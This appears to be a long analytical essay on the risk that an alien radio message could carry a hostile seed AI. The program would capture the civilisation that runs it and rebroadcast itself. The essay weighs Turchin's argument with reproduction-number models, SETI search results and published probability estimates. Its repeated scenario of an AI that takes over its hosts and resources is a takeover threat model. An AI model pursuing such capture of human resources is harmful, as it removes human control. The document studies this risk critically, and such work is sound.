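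The general idea that rare, loud senders can drown out common, quiet ones is sound. Kipping (2025), in *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, points out that a galaxy like the Milky Way has only about two supernovae a century, yet astronomers find thousands a year because they are so bright. Because range grows with the square root of luminosity L, the volume of space within range grows as L^(3/2). If loud civilisations make up a small fraction η of the total at any time, the ratio of loud to quiet detections is therefore about

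η × (L_loud / L_quiet)^(3/2)

By this formula, a sender ten million times as bright as the others would match about 30 billion of them, so Turchin's figure may be too low. However, the formula assumes that civilisations are spread evenly through space. Over long distances in a flat galaxy, the number within range grows only with the square of the distance, which brings the answer back to ten million. Kipping also doesn't discuss hostile programs, and his example of the brightest thing a civilisation like ours could do is a global nuclear war.

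Selection might also work against conspicuous senders. *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) proposes that evolution favours inconspicuous civilisations, whether or not they choose to hide, though it acknowledges that such ideas are hard to test or argue for rigorously. If conspicuous civilisations tend to be short-lived, a solar system converted into a transmitter would be in great danger. But destroying it would not stop the signals it had already sent, so the program could still spread if each transmitter lasted long enough to convert another system.

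### Copying without harm

A message can spread by copying without harming anyone. Turchin repeats Moravec's suggestion of a message that orders its readers to rebroadcast it in ten thousand directions with ten million watts of power, and ends with "Or else." At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, ten million watts costs about $9 million a year, which a government worried by the threat might pay. Turchin also imagines a message that warns of a physics experiment that would destroy the universe and asks readers to pass the warning on. Neither message needs a seed AI or an emulator, but readers would have to understand a threat or a request, which is much harder to explain than a simple computer.

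Turchin expects the ruthless programs to win anyway. A mild program might build a transmitter beyond the orbit of Pluto and leave humanity alone. But the most powerful transmitter would need all the matter and energy in the solar system, and the surviving humans might one day destroy the mild program's smaller one. This reasoning is good, but it assumes that both kinds of program already exist and have competed for many generations.

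### Could the code evolve without an author?

Ćirković described to io9 a virus with no author that would take over human resources to transmit itself across the galaxy. Turchin raises a similar possibility, that a harmless research program mutated and became "cancerous".

Random mutation seems unlikely to produce such programs. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes how designers could stop self-copying spacecraft from evolving by using several layers of error correction and limiting the number of generations. A program sent between stars needs error correction to arrive in working order, which would also remove most mutations. Error correction would not stop an AI from deliberately rewriting itself.

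Evolution inside a network would also favour the wrong abilities for spreading between stars. A computer virus spreads by exploiting particular machines, whereas an interstellar program has to come with lessons in arithmetic and a description of a computer for readers who have never seen one. Such lessons would not help a virus in its home network, so there is no reason for them to evolve. Ćirković's suggestion is more plausible if the thing that escapes is already intelligent enough to write the lessons itself.

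### A reproduction number for messages

The missing third premise is a familiar question in the study of epidemics. King, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, define the basic reproduction number as the average number of new infections that one case causes when everybody else is susceptible. An epidemic tends to grow if the number is above one and to die out if it is below one. For measles it can be between 12 and 18. The equivalent for a self-copying message is

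R = N × d × u × r × c

where N is the number of civilisations that one captured sender reaches during their naïve stage, and the other factors are the chances that such a civilisation detects the message (d), understands it (u) and runs the program (r), and that the program then captures the civilisation and rebroadcasts itself (c). Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

Turchin's earlier draft contains figures that can be used to estimate N. He imagines a sender in the Andromeda galaxy, about 2 million light years away, that also sends ships at half the speed of light. The message is useful only until the ships arrive. The ships would take 4 million years and the signal 2 million, so the signal has a lead of 2 million years, not the 1 million he gives. To reach even one naïve civilisation in that time, the sender needs a new one to arise in the Milky Way about every 2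 million years. At that rate, about 2,500 would have arisen in the past 5 billion years, and all of them would have to have fallen silent.

In his other example, the ships travel at 1% of the speed of light, which gives the message a lead of about 200 million years. If a civilisation arises in the Milky Way every 500 million years, N is 0.4. R cannot exceed N, so a program that could reach only one such galaxy would die out even if it captured every civilisation that received it.

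But a captured civilisation might transmit to many galaxies. Suppose it can reach 100 galaxies like this one, so N is 40. The two cases below are an original illustration, not published estimates, and nobody knows the true values.

| Input | Case above one | Case below one |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations reached in time (N) | 40 | 40 |
| Chance of detecting the message (d) | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of understanding it (u) | 50% | 30% |
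| Chance of running the program (r) | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the program captures the civilisation and rebroadcasts itself (c) | 40% | 20% |
| Reproduction number (R) | 2 | 0.12 |

In the first case, one captured civilisation leads to an average of about a thousand new captures in the tenth generation. In the second, it leads to an average of about 0.14 further captures in total. With N at 40, the process can sustain itself only if a civilisation reached in time has at least a 2.5% chance of going through all four steps.

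Doubling cannot continue for long even in the first case. Turchin supposes that civilisations are 100 million light years apart and that the first appeared 5 billion years ago, which allows 50 generations if no signal has to wait for a victim. After about a dozen doublings, the program would need more victims than there are civilisations within reach. After that, it could spread only as fast as light reaches new territory.

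### The earlier objections as factors

The objections about decoding and hardware affect u and r in this formula. Doubts about whether a stranger could read the message lower u. Trials with messages written by humans suggest that u need not be tiny for a simple computer, but we cannot use them to estimate u for aliens. Caution lowers r, as does the difficulty of emulating the computer or finding a real one powerful enough. However, a captured sender could repeat its message for millions of years. This would raise d, and also r, since nobody could contain a repeating signal, according to Hippke and Learned.

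A sceptic only needs to show that R is below 1, not that an attack is impossible. If readers are twenty times less likely to understand the message than in the first case, R falls from 2 to 0.1 and the process dies out. But if each sender also reaches twenty times as many civilisations, R returns to 2. The objections therefore have to be weighed against N, the number of civilisations each sender reaches, for which there is no good evidence either.

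Some of the factors are the same for every civilisation. One is whether a capable seed AI can fit into a message, which is a fact about programs. Suppose c is 40% in the first case because there is a 40% chance that such programs can exist, and that if they can, they always succeed. Then R has a 40% chance of being 5 and a 60% chance of being zero, and 2 is only the average.

A change that raises one factor can also lower another. Turchin points out that if AI is easy to build, civilisations soon have their own and the naïve stage is short, which lowers N. If AI is difficult to build or unstable, there may be no compact program to send. He concludes that the attack works only if AI is moderately difficult to build.

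### One start and many successes

Turchin's claim that one start is enough is nearly right when R is above one. Breban and Schneider (2024), in *Emergence failure of early epidemics*, explain that a single case can still die out by chance. In one standard model the probability p of this satisfies

p = exp[−R(1 − p)]

For an R of 2, p is about 20%. Ten independent starts would all fail only about once in eight million times.

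A single start is more likely to fail when some civilisations spread the message much more than others. King and colleagues note that an outbreak is less likely to take off when a few people cause most infections. Suppose only one captured civilisation in ten is well placed to transmit, and each of those captures 20 others on average. R is still 2, but a single start now fails about 92% of the time.

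If R is below one, a single initial attack is not enough. The ten-million figure still matters because even a few captured civilisations would transmit a great deal. If one civilisation in ten million starts an attack and R is 0.12, then on Turchin's estimate of their spending, captured civilisations would account for about 12% of everything transmitted, not counting the original attackers. If only one in ten billion starts an attack, their share falls to about 0.01%. The number of civilisations with a motive to attack therefore matters again.

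Turchin's best reply is that the program would improve. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* models an animal disease that spreads poorly among people but enters the population repeatedly, until one introduction leads to an adapted form. Breban and Schneider find that the original disease's reproduction number matters more than how often it mutates. By their approximation, if one case in a thousand produces a mutant with a reproduction number of 2, the chance of an epidemic is about one in 1,800 when the original number is 0.12, and about one in 200 when it is 0.9.

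After capturing one species, an AI would know far more about how such species think and what persuades them, so it could rewrite the message before sending it on instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. If the first capture always raised R from 0.12 to 2, each start would have about a 9% chance of lasting success, and at least one of a few dozen starts would almost certainly succeed. This is a serious problem for sceptics who rely on the second case in the table. However, the program would learn about only one species from each capture, and it would learn nothing from failures because no news of them comes back. At a spacing of 100 million light years, even news of a success would take 200 million years from the original transmission to arrive. Better persuasion also cannot lengthen any species' naïve stage.

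Selection between rival programs could also help. If two equally common programs have reproduction numbers of 1.2 and 1.1, and neither runs short of victims, the first will outnumber the second by nearly 80 to 1 after 50 generations. A message that reached Earth after that many generations would probably be much better than anything its first author wrote, so evidence about how humans fare with first attempts would tell us little about it. But selection can improve only programs that are already spreading, so it cannot explain how the first one succeeded.

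### Competition from ships

Self-copying messages would also have to compete with self-copying spacecraft. Turchin reports an objection from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects an advanced alien AI to spread in tiny probes at almost the speed of light, so it would not need messages. The essayist Gwern added, in a comment on Turchin's first draft, that a message has no effect on the billions of dead planets it passes, while a probe could presumably use any system. The selection argument itself therefore seems to favour probes.

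Turchin replies that probes need time to accelerate, slow down and copy themselves, and that people can exist only where the probes have not yet arrived. At half the speed of light, probes have reached only an eighth of the volume that signals have, so only messages have reached the other seven eighths. At 99% of the speed of light, that share falls to 3%. The argument is therefore strongest if interstellar travel stays slow even for a very capable AI.

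Crowding out also requires naïve civilisations to arise often but rarely become powerful, since powerful ones would already have filled the space between them with their own ships and programs. Turchin concedes that such combinations of conditions are "not very probable". He also accepts that selection should favour strong signals from many sources, which nobody has seen. If people found a self-copying message, he says, it would be evidence that most civilisations at humanity's stage die out.

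## How likely is any message to be detected?

A hostile program can do nothing until somebody detects the message that carries it, which may never happen. People have been searching since 1960, but Anderson and colleagues, who analysed the SETI@home detections, wrote in 2025 that nobody had made a repeatable detection of an interstellar technosignature. The surveys published since then have not found one either. There may be nobody out there, in which case the hazard does not exist, but it may also be that astronomers have barely started looking and a message could turn up next year.

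### Whether anyone is there

The usual starting point is an equation that Drake devised for N, the number of civilisations in the galaxy that humans could detect:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

Here R* is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the fraction of stars with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets in each such system. The term fl is the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, fi is the fraction of those that develop intelligence, and fc is the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

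Most people who use the Drake equation enter a single guess for each factor to estimate N, the expected number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, report that 64% of the published results are above 100. If N were really 100, the chance of an empty galaxy would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and it would be very strange that we have detected no one.

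"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" argues that the absence of visible aliens seems strange because people treat guesses as certainties. In its toy example, nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation arising at a star, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain 100 civilisations. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range and repeats this many times, 21% of the simulated galaxies are empty. A few very low draws can make the product tiny, and high draws cannot make up for them because no factor exceeds 0.2.

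"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives every factor in the Drake equation a wide range. The range for the origin of life is by far the widest, because nobody knows how chemistry turns into biology. It is centred on one origin per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean value of N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, is 27 million, but the median is only 0.32. N is below 1 in 52% of cases, which the paper treats as the probability that humans are alone in the galaxy. In 38% of cases, N is so low that humans would be alone in the observable universe. When each factor is drawn from other researchers' published estimates instead, these probabilities fall to 30% and 10%.

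They then took account of the fact that nobody has seen any aliens:

| Evidence added | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using most of the starlight in any of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No civilisation has ever settled this part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

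Radio searches hardly change the figure. It rises sharply if we assume that some old civilisation would have settled the galaxy and that people would have noticed. Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, give a reason to doubt this. Humans can cross the Earth in days, yet most places on it show no obvious sign of them, and nobody has searched the solar system thoroughly for alien machines. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that settlement is awkward to fit into Drake's equation, and that the figure moves back towards 52% if people might systematically fail to recognise aliens.

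The 52% depends heavily on a judgement about the standard deviation for the origin of life. If it were 5 orders of magnitude instead of 50, the chance that life starts on fewer than one in ten billion habitable planets would fall from 42% to 2%. Sandberg and colleagues have reasons for a very wide range, such as the enormous uncertainty about how much of a young planet had suitable chemistry, but nobody has measured that range.

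A 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy only halves the danger from alien messages. In the other half of cases the galaxy may be crowded, which is why the average number of civilisations is so high. The settlement figure helps the sceptic much more, since it leaves only a 0.4% chance that another civilisation exists in the galaxy. But it also leaves a 15% chance that one exists somewhere in the observable universe, and Turchin's argument relies on senders in other galaxies.

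### What the searches have found

*Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026) describes a search of about 70,000 stars with the 100-metre Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia. The search picked up about 100 million narrow-band signals, all from human technology. When a reliable search of n stars finds nothing, the fraction of stars with a detectable transmitter is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After allowing for signals that the software would miss, Margot estimates that at most one star in 16,000 has a detectable transmitter, out to 20,000 light years. This limit applies only to transmitters that would look at least 2,300 times as bright as the old Arecibo radar. If one in 16,000 of the galaxy's 100 billion or more stars had such a transmitter, there would be over six million of them.

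The limit also assumes that the transmitter always points at Earth. If it does so for only a fraction D of the time, the limit must be divided by D. The Benfords' largest beacon would reach each listener for about one second a year, so D is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing by this puts the limit far above 100%, which means that every star could have such a beacon.

Breakthrough Listen has searched on a larger scale. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* reports that the project's automated system at the MeerKAT telescope in South Africa has completed about 1.2 million usable pointings since mid-2022. The project's best-known candidate, BLC1, appeared in recordings of Proxima Centauri, the closest star to the Sun, and was the first signal to pass all the team's filters. The team found similar signals in recordings of other parts of the sky, which showed that BLC1 was human interference.

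These searches mostly look for signals a few hertz wide. A message that carried a large program quickly would occupy a much wider band, and software tuned to narrow signals could miss it. In *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, Croft (2026) therefore used a general sky survey to look for any excess radio power from stars within 326 light years. Radio sources coincided with 51 of the stars. Fifty were known natural emitters, and the remaining source was not actually at its star.

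Flares on active stars can look like transmitters, so Croft set the strictest limits on quieter stars that are similar to the Sun or somewhat hotter or cooler. Fewer than one in 6,700 of them has a steady transmitter above 10⁹ watts per hertz. Over the survey's 2-gigahertz band, that comes to 2 × 10¹⁸ watts, or about 90,000 Arecibo radars. The survey could easily have missed a weaker message. Even so, *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) estimates that ordinary radio surveys have probably covered more of the relevant positions and wavelengths within 650 light years than all dedicated SETI programmes together.

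Wright and colleagues calculated how much of the search space people had covered by 2018. Their "cosmic haystack" has eight dimensions: three for position, and one each for sensitivity, frequency, bandwidth, repetition rate and polarisation. It extends about 33,000 light years from Earth and includes transmitters as weak as the Arecibo radar, at frequencies from 10 megahertz to 115 gigahertz. Surveys had covered 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of it, which is like searching 8,000 litres of the Earth's oceans. An earlier estimate by Jill Tarter and colleagues, quoted in *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019), ranged from 5 × 10⁻²⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, depending on how long transmitters last.

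A new survey adds little to such a total. Sheikh, Hort and colleagues plan to spend about four years watching the part of the sky directly opposite the Sun (*A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point*, 2026). Aliens in that direction would see the Earth pass in front of the Sun and might choose that moment to transmit. They found nothing in three pilot nights. By Wright's method, the full survey would cover at most 3.1 × 10⁻²⁰ of the haystack, or about another 40 litres.

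These fractions depend on the haystack's boundaries. Reducing the radius to 3,300 light years would make the haystack 100,000 times smaller, but it would exclude most of what people have searched, so the covered fraction would rise only about a hundredfold. Wright and colleagues point out that if the haystack contains many needles, people can find one without searching all of it. Coverage is many orders of magnitude better for permanent signals from nearby stars, where a transmitter seems more likely than in empty space.

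*Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI* (2025) argues that a lack of detections is significant only if the searches would probably have found a signal had one existed. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) lists four reasons a survey might detect nothing from a galaxy: the galaxy is outside the survey, it is in a part of the survey where detection was unlikely, its broadcasts are undetectable, or it has no broadcasts. By these standards, the null results are good evidence against bright, permanent transmitters at nearby stars, but weak evidence against most other transmitters. A sceptic who attributes the lack of detections to poor coverage should expect the chance of a detection to grow as coverage improves. MeerKAT, for example, processed almost six times as many beams in its third year as in its first.

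### Detections with nothing to run

A successful search would probably not deliver a program. Garrett calls a simple carrier wave "inert" because it reveals only that a transmitter exists. Waste heat or a giant structure would likewise reveal only that a civilization exists. Narrowband signals are the easiest to tell apart from natural ones, but Margot notes that they carry little information. A signal 3 hertz wide, about the resolution of his search, might carry 3 bits a second. At that rate, a genome-sized program of 6 gigabits would take more than 60 years to arrive.

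Even a real message might at first appear to contain no information. Billingham and Benford estimate that a 70-metre dish could detect the Cosmic Call transmission from 108 light years away but read it only within 3 light years. If listeners were spread evenly through space, 99.998% of those who could detect the message would be unable to read it.

The Wow! signal, which had no detectable content, might be an example of this. Williams (2026) writes in *A Brief-ish History of SETI. Part IX* that the observatory that recorded it failed to find it again in 22 years of follow-up. Recent papers attribute it to a hydrogen cloud that suddenly brightened. But Cooper points out that if aliens did send it, they may have been so far away that the telescope could register only the signal's energy, not its content.

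This protection may not last, because a detected tone, though harmless in itself, would lead astronomers to point large telescopes at its source and look for more. Garrett warns that a narrow carrier could accompany a weaker, wider signal that only deeper observations would reveal, and Margot expects a major effort to find one. The attack Turchin imagines begins with a beacon meant to prompt such a search.

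### Expansion close to the speed of light

The senders with the most power to spare would be expansionist civilisations, which spread through space and visibly change what they occupy. The economist Robin Hanson and colleagues argue that these civilisations, which some papers call "grabby", prevent new ones from arising in the space they take. That could explain why humans appeared fairly early in the history of the universe. Hanson also infers that they spread at more than half the speed of light, because slower ones would be easier to see, with some covering more of the sky than the full Moon, and nobody has seen any.

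When a civilisation expands fast, little of the space its signals have reached is still unoccupied. Suppose it spreads in all directions at a fraction v of the speed of light and transmits from the start. As with Turchin's signals and probes, the signals fill a larger sphere than the settlements. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the unoccupied share of the signal-filled volume is 1 − v³. At a distance of d light years, the ships arrive d × (1/v − 1) years after the first signal.

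| Speed of expansion | Signal-filled volume not yet occupied | Gap between signal and ships at 100 million light years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 87.5% | 100 million years |
| 80% | 48.8% | 25 million years |
| 90% | 27.1% | 11 million years |
| 99% | 3.0% | 1 million years |

These shares leave out places that no signal has reached, so they are not the probability that humans are within range of a message. Suppose that signals from expansionist civilisations fill 40% of the universe without overlapping. Humans must be in unoccupied space, and signals would have reached about 15% of that space if the civilisations expand at 90% of light speed, but only 2% if they expand at 99%. Very fast expansion would therefore make a message unlikely even in a fairly crowded universe.

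Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated that an expansionist civilisation could reach 80% of light speed with fusion rockets and 99% with coilguns, which launch objects magnetically. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that anyone could be more than 90% confident of speeds above 90% of light speed, because our knowledge of physics and cosmology is so incomplete. His doubt is reasonable and matters a great deal. If there is a 90% chance of expansion at 99% of light speed and a 10% chance of expansion at 50%, the average unoccupied share is about 11%, and more than three quarters of that comes from the slow case. However, slow expanders are also the ones astronomers should have noticed, unless the space they occupy looks much like any other.

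### The missing beacon

A determined sender should have been even easier to notice. The computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that sky surveys find quasars, the very bright centres of some galaxies, from across the universe, although a quasar is only about 100 times as luminous as a galaxy. A civilisation that could convert matter into energy could make an equally conspicuous beacon. Surveys might have missed it, since dust hides some objects and no survey covers the whole sky. But if astronomers had a 90% chance of noticing such a beacon, the fact that they haven't seen one makes a determined sender about a tenth as likely as before. This counts especially against the captured civilisations in the selection argument, which are supposed to spend much of their energy on transmitting.

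A possible reply is that the sender does not want people to find the message too early. Karl Jansky first picked up radio waves from space in 1932. If he had received a powerful message then, people would have had decades to study it before they had a computer that could run its program, and they might have worked out what it was for. A careful sender might therefore make the message detectable only to listeners who already have suitable computers.

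A faint signal would not achieve this, because one that only the largest telescopes could detect at 1,000 light years would be a hundred times as strong at 100. The senders could do better by spreading the signal over such a wide band that it looked like noise until a fast computer searched for the right pattern. But they would then have to guess which patterns strangers would search for, and would miss everyone who searched for something else. They would also give up the advantage of being loud, on which the selection argument depends. So the reply is right that a hostile sender could be out there despite the silence, but such a sender would capture far fewer victims and have less reason to transmit.

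### Before and after a detection

All these arguments concern the probability that a message will be found, so they stop mattering once somebody finds one. Suppose, for illustration, that people have a one in 100,000 chance of receiving a readable message this century, and that such a message has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then one in 100 million today, but rises to one in 1,000 once people receive a readable message.

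The low prior probability of detecting a message is a good reason to spend little on the problem now, and certainly not to give up SETI. It doesn't justify running a program from a message that has already arrived, though people who had spent decades thinking of alien messages as too unlikely to worry about might easily think it did.

They may also have no clear moment at which to change their minds. Garrett expects astronomers to recognise a signal's content gradually. Perhaps they will notice some structure first, then recover a string of symbols, and understand it only much later. He thinks that in most realistic cases the raw data, or the means of obtaining them, will be widely available before anyone knows what the data contain.

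## What the objections add up to in numbers

Very few people have put a probability on catastrophe from an alien message, and their figures differ enormously. Turchin gives no overall number. In 2022 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and existential risk, estimated a 0.1 to 0.2% chance that SETI will cause human extinction within 1,000 years. One reader replying to him put the danger at "trillionths of a percent", which is about 100 billion times smaller.

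### Barnett's estimate

Barnett thought there was roughly a 99% chance that at least one of several objections makes the risk minimal. His main objections were that expansionist civilisations would arrive soon after their own signals, and that people would already have seen them or heard from them. If every objection fails, he put the chance of extinction within 1,000 years at 10 to 20%. Ignoring any risk in the other 99% of cases, this gives

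0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1% and 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2%

Barnett called the estimate "highly non-robust", and one more objection could cut it tenfold. Two independent objections that are each 90% likely to be right have a 1% chance of both being wrong, which is Barnett's figure. A third, also independent and equally likely to be right, would cut this to 0.1%, and the risk to between 0.01% and 0.02%. Barnett's objections all concern where expansionist civilisations are and how they behave, so a sceptic could add doubts about language or about whether a small seed AI can exist. But Barnett may already have allowed for these in his 10 to 20%, which he does not break down.

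Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) argue in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* that a hostile message can succeed only during the naïve stage. If so, the period of 1,000 years is also questionable. If humanity leaves that stage in 50 years, and the risk is the same every year until then, Barnett's figure falls to a twentieth, or 0.005 to 0.01%. The longer period makes more sense if an older alien AI could still defeat a human-built one.

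### Six stages multiplied

The reader who disagreed with Barnett granted that there might be expansionist aliens nearby, then listed six stages that an attack has to pass and gave each a probability. Each probability assumes that the attack has passed the earlier stages.

| Stage | Message not aimed at anyone in particular | Message designed for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding: the message makes sense to its receivers | No chance | 1% |
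| System complexity: the code works on human computers | No chance | 10% |
| Transmission fidelity: the program arrives intact | 0.01% | 1% |
| Computing power: whoever runs it has enough | No chance | 1% |
| Information density: the message holds enough to make a working AI | 1% | 100% |
| Human caution: people fail to stop it | 1% | 10% |

For a message designed for humans, the product is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁸

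or one in 100 million. A trillionth of a percent is 10⁻¹⁴, so the reader's own stages give a risk a million times larger than the one stated in the same comment. The two figures would agree if only one nearby civilisation in a million would aim such a message at Earth, but the comment does not suggest this.

The reader admitted that the probabilities were "completely spitballed", but the mismatch is still a good reason to be wary of very small numbers that come from intuition. Both 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁴ feel like "practically never", and a phrase like "trillionths of a percent" mostly expresses how silly the idea seems. Multiplying probabilities gives 10⁻¹⁴ only if an attack has to pass something like seven stages with a 1% chance at each.

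The stages mix up the two routes to harm. System complexity and transmission fidelity are much smaller obstacles for an invited program, because human engineers would write the emulator and error-correcting codes would repair the data. Setting both to 100% raises the product to 10⁻⁵.

The stages that depend on people are just as uncertain. *Could a single alien message destroy us*, a video script that Barnett first drafted, says the probability of extinction in this way is small. But one commenter expected dozens of people to have a published alien AI running well on their PCs within 12 hours. If so, limited computing power and human caution would offer hardly any protection. Setting those two stages to 100% as well gives a product of 1%.

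| Stages set to 100% | Chance that a message designed for humans succeeds |
|---|---|
| None beyond the reader's own | 1 in 100 million |
| System complexity and transmission fidelity | 1 in 100,000 |
| Those two, computing power and human caution | 1 in 100 |

The last row is too pessimistic, because a program that needs a data centre would not run well on a PC. But the middle row is fairer to the invited program than the first row, while keeping the reader's low figures for understanding, computing power and caution. All three rows assume that somebody hostile has sent the message and that people have received it, which may be very unlikely. Barnett's figure also accounts for how likely those conditions are, so it is not directly comparable with the figures here.

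### One capable sender can pass several stages

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is valid if each one takes the earlier successes into account, but people often forget to do this. A sender who can make a message understandable to humans is probably unusually capable, and so is more likely to succeed at the next stage.

Suppose that 1,000 civilisations each design a message for humans. Ten are capable senders with a 90% chance of passing each of the first three stages, while the other 990 have a 0.1% chance at each. On average, nine capable senders and one other will pass the first stage. That is 1% of the total, which matches the reader's figure for understanding. Since nine of those ten senders are capable, their average chance at the second stage is about 81%, not 10%. About seven of the original 1,000 pass all three stages. If the reader's figures for the later stages are right,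 the final probability is about seven in a million, or 700 times the original product.

This example assumes that the capable senders are very capable, and a sceptic may doubt that any such senders exist. It also keeps the figures for the last stages unchanged, because those stages depend partly on Earth. Humanity's computers and habits are the same whoever sends the message, though a more capable sender might write a smaller program or make a more tempting offer.

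The links between stages can also reduce the risk. If a message is clear enough to run, people can tell that it contains a program, so success at the first stage may make them more careful at the last. And if a compact seed AI is impossible, every sender fails, however capable. So although the multiplication gives very little support to a number as small as 10⁻⁸, the stages do not show that the risk is higher.

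### When the argument itself may be wrong

There is a more general reason to distrust tiny probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

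Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if so, the possibility of a flaw adds a one in a million chance of disaster, a thousand times the report's figure. Even when a report concludes that disaster is impossible, the probability is zero only if its argument is right. The same is true of the "no chance" entries for messages not aimed at anyone in particular. Zero is much too confident there, because self-explaining messages are meant for that situation.

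Ord and colleagues use particle colliders as their main example. One safety analysis used about 30 steps to conclude that the chance of a collider producing a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far more than the risk the analysis was meant to measure. Other researchers later found a flaw in how the analysis took the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, since nobody could be around to observe a planet that had not survived. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, so finding a flaw does not always mean the danger was greater.

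Physicists have cited probabilities much lower than two in a billion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist, discussing black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

Mistakes are common in calculations about alien messages, so a one in 1,000 chance of error would be optimistic. Leech and Caballero both made arithmetic errors, and Barnett gives 28.1% for a share of space that is really 27.1%. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that a wave of alien machines has a two in a million chance of reaching Earth in a particular 1,000-year period, if civilisations are a billion light years apart and the wave moves at half the speed of light. But the wave would take two billion years to travel that far, which makes the chance one in two million. Most of these errors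 have little effect on the conclusions, but a mistaken assumption could change them substantially.

The reader's product can be corrected in the same way. The figures for error below are illustrations, since nobody knows the true ones.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not needed | 1 in 100 million |
| 10% | 1 in a million | about 1 in 9 million |
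| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

The overall probability depends almost entirely on the middle column, which is the hardest to estimate. That figure need not be large, because even if the sceptic is wrong about language, for example, a hostile sender still has to exist and somebody still has to run the program. Ord and colleagues accept that independent arguments can make the remaining doubt much smaller. Three independent arguments, each with a 10% chance of error, would all fail one time in 1,000. But if two of them share an assumption about the senders' abilities and fail together, all three would fail one time in 100. The sceptic's most useful arguments are therefore those that have least in common, such as the rarity of life and the difficulty of building a compact seed AI.

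### Does this make every imagined danger serious?

A sceptic can reply that anybody can invent a way for the world to end, and no argument against it will be perfectly certain. If tiny probabilities matter, a big enough imaginary disaster could justify forbidding almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes this objection, known as "Pascal's mugging", but argues that it is irrelevant to human-built AI because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Someone who accepts Barnett's 0.1% could say the same about alien messages, but someone who thinks the risk is one in 100 million could not.

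Ord and colleagues considered dropping a pencil, which nobody can prove is safe. They answered that a dropped pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. They also noted that people can correctly predict probabilities below one in a million, or nobody could run a lottery. Lottery odds are easy to calculate because people designed the lottery and know how it works.

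This answer only partly meets the sceptic's objection. Turchin has described, step by step, how a hostile message might cause a catastrophe, which makes it different from the pencil. But a detailed story is weak evidence that something will happen, and people can write such stories about thousands of dangers. If 1,000 of them each had Barnett's upper probability of 0.2%, humanity would have only about a 14% chance of surviving the next 1,000 years. Most imagined dangers must therefore be much less likely than that, unless humanity's prospects are terrible. The sceptic is right to start with a low probability and to ask for evidence before raising it, though this does not justify a figure as low as 10⁻¹⁴.

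### Beside other dangers

Comparisons with better-known risks are useful only if they cover the same period.

| Danger | Published estimate | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from an alien message | 0.1 to 0.2% in 1,000 years (Barnett) | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 |
| Large asteroid impact | About 1 in a billion a year (cited by Ord and colleagues) | 1 in 10 million |
| Aliens arriving in person | 1 in 40 million this century (Turchin) | 1 in 40 million |

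The last figure comes from Turchin (2018), an earlier draft of the paper with Denkenberger, which assumes that aliens were equally likely to arrive at any time in the Earth's history. Both versions rank a hostile message among the biggest risks connected with aliens and an invasion among the smallest. This is because ships would have to happen to arrive now, whereas a repeating message can be picked up whenever somebody builds a radio telescope.

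Barnett estimates that an alien message is 1,000 to 2,000 times as likely to destroy humanity as a large asteroid is to hit the Earth. Leech ranked an asteroid "several orders of magnitude" higher, but he was considering only a direct attack, so the two estimates do not really conflict. Taken literally, his calculation would put the asteroid ahead by far more than that, nearly 2,000 orders of magnitude. "Several" is the more sensible claim, since no argument about unknown senders can be as certain as his exponents imply.

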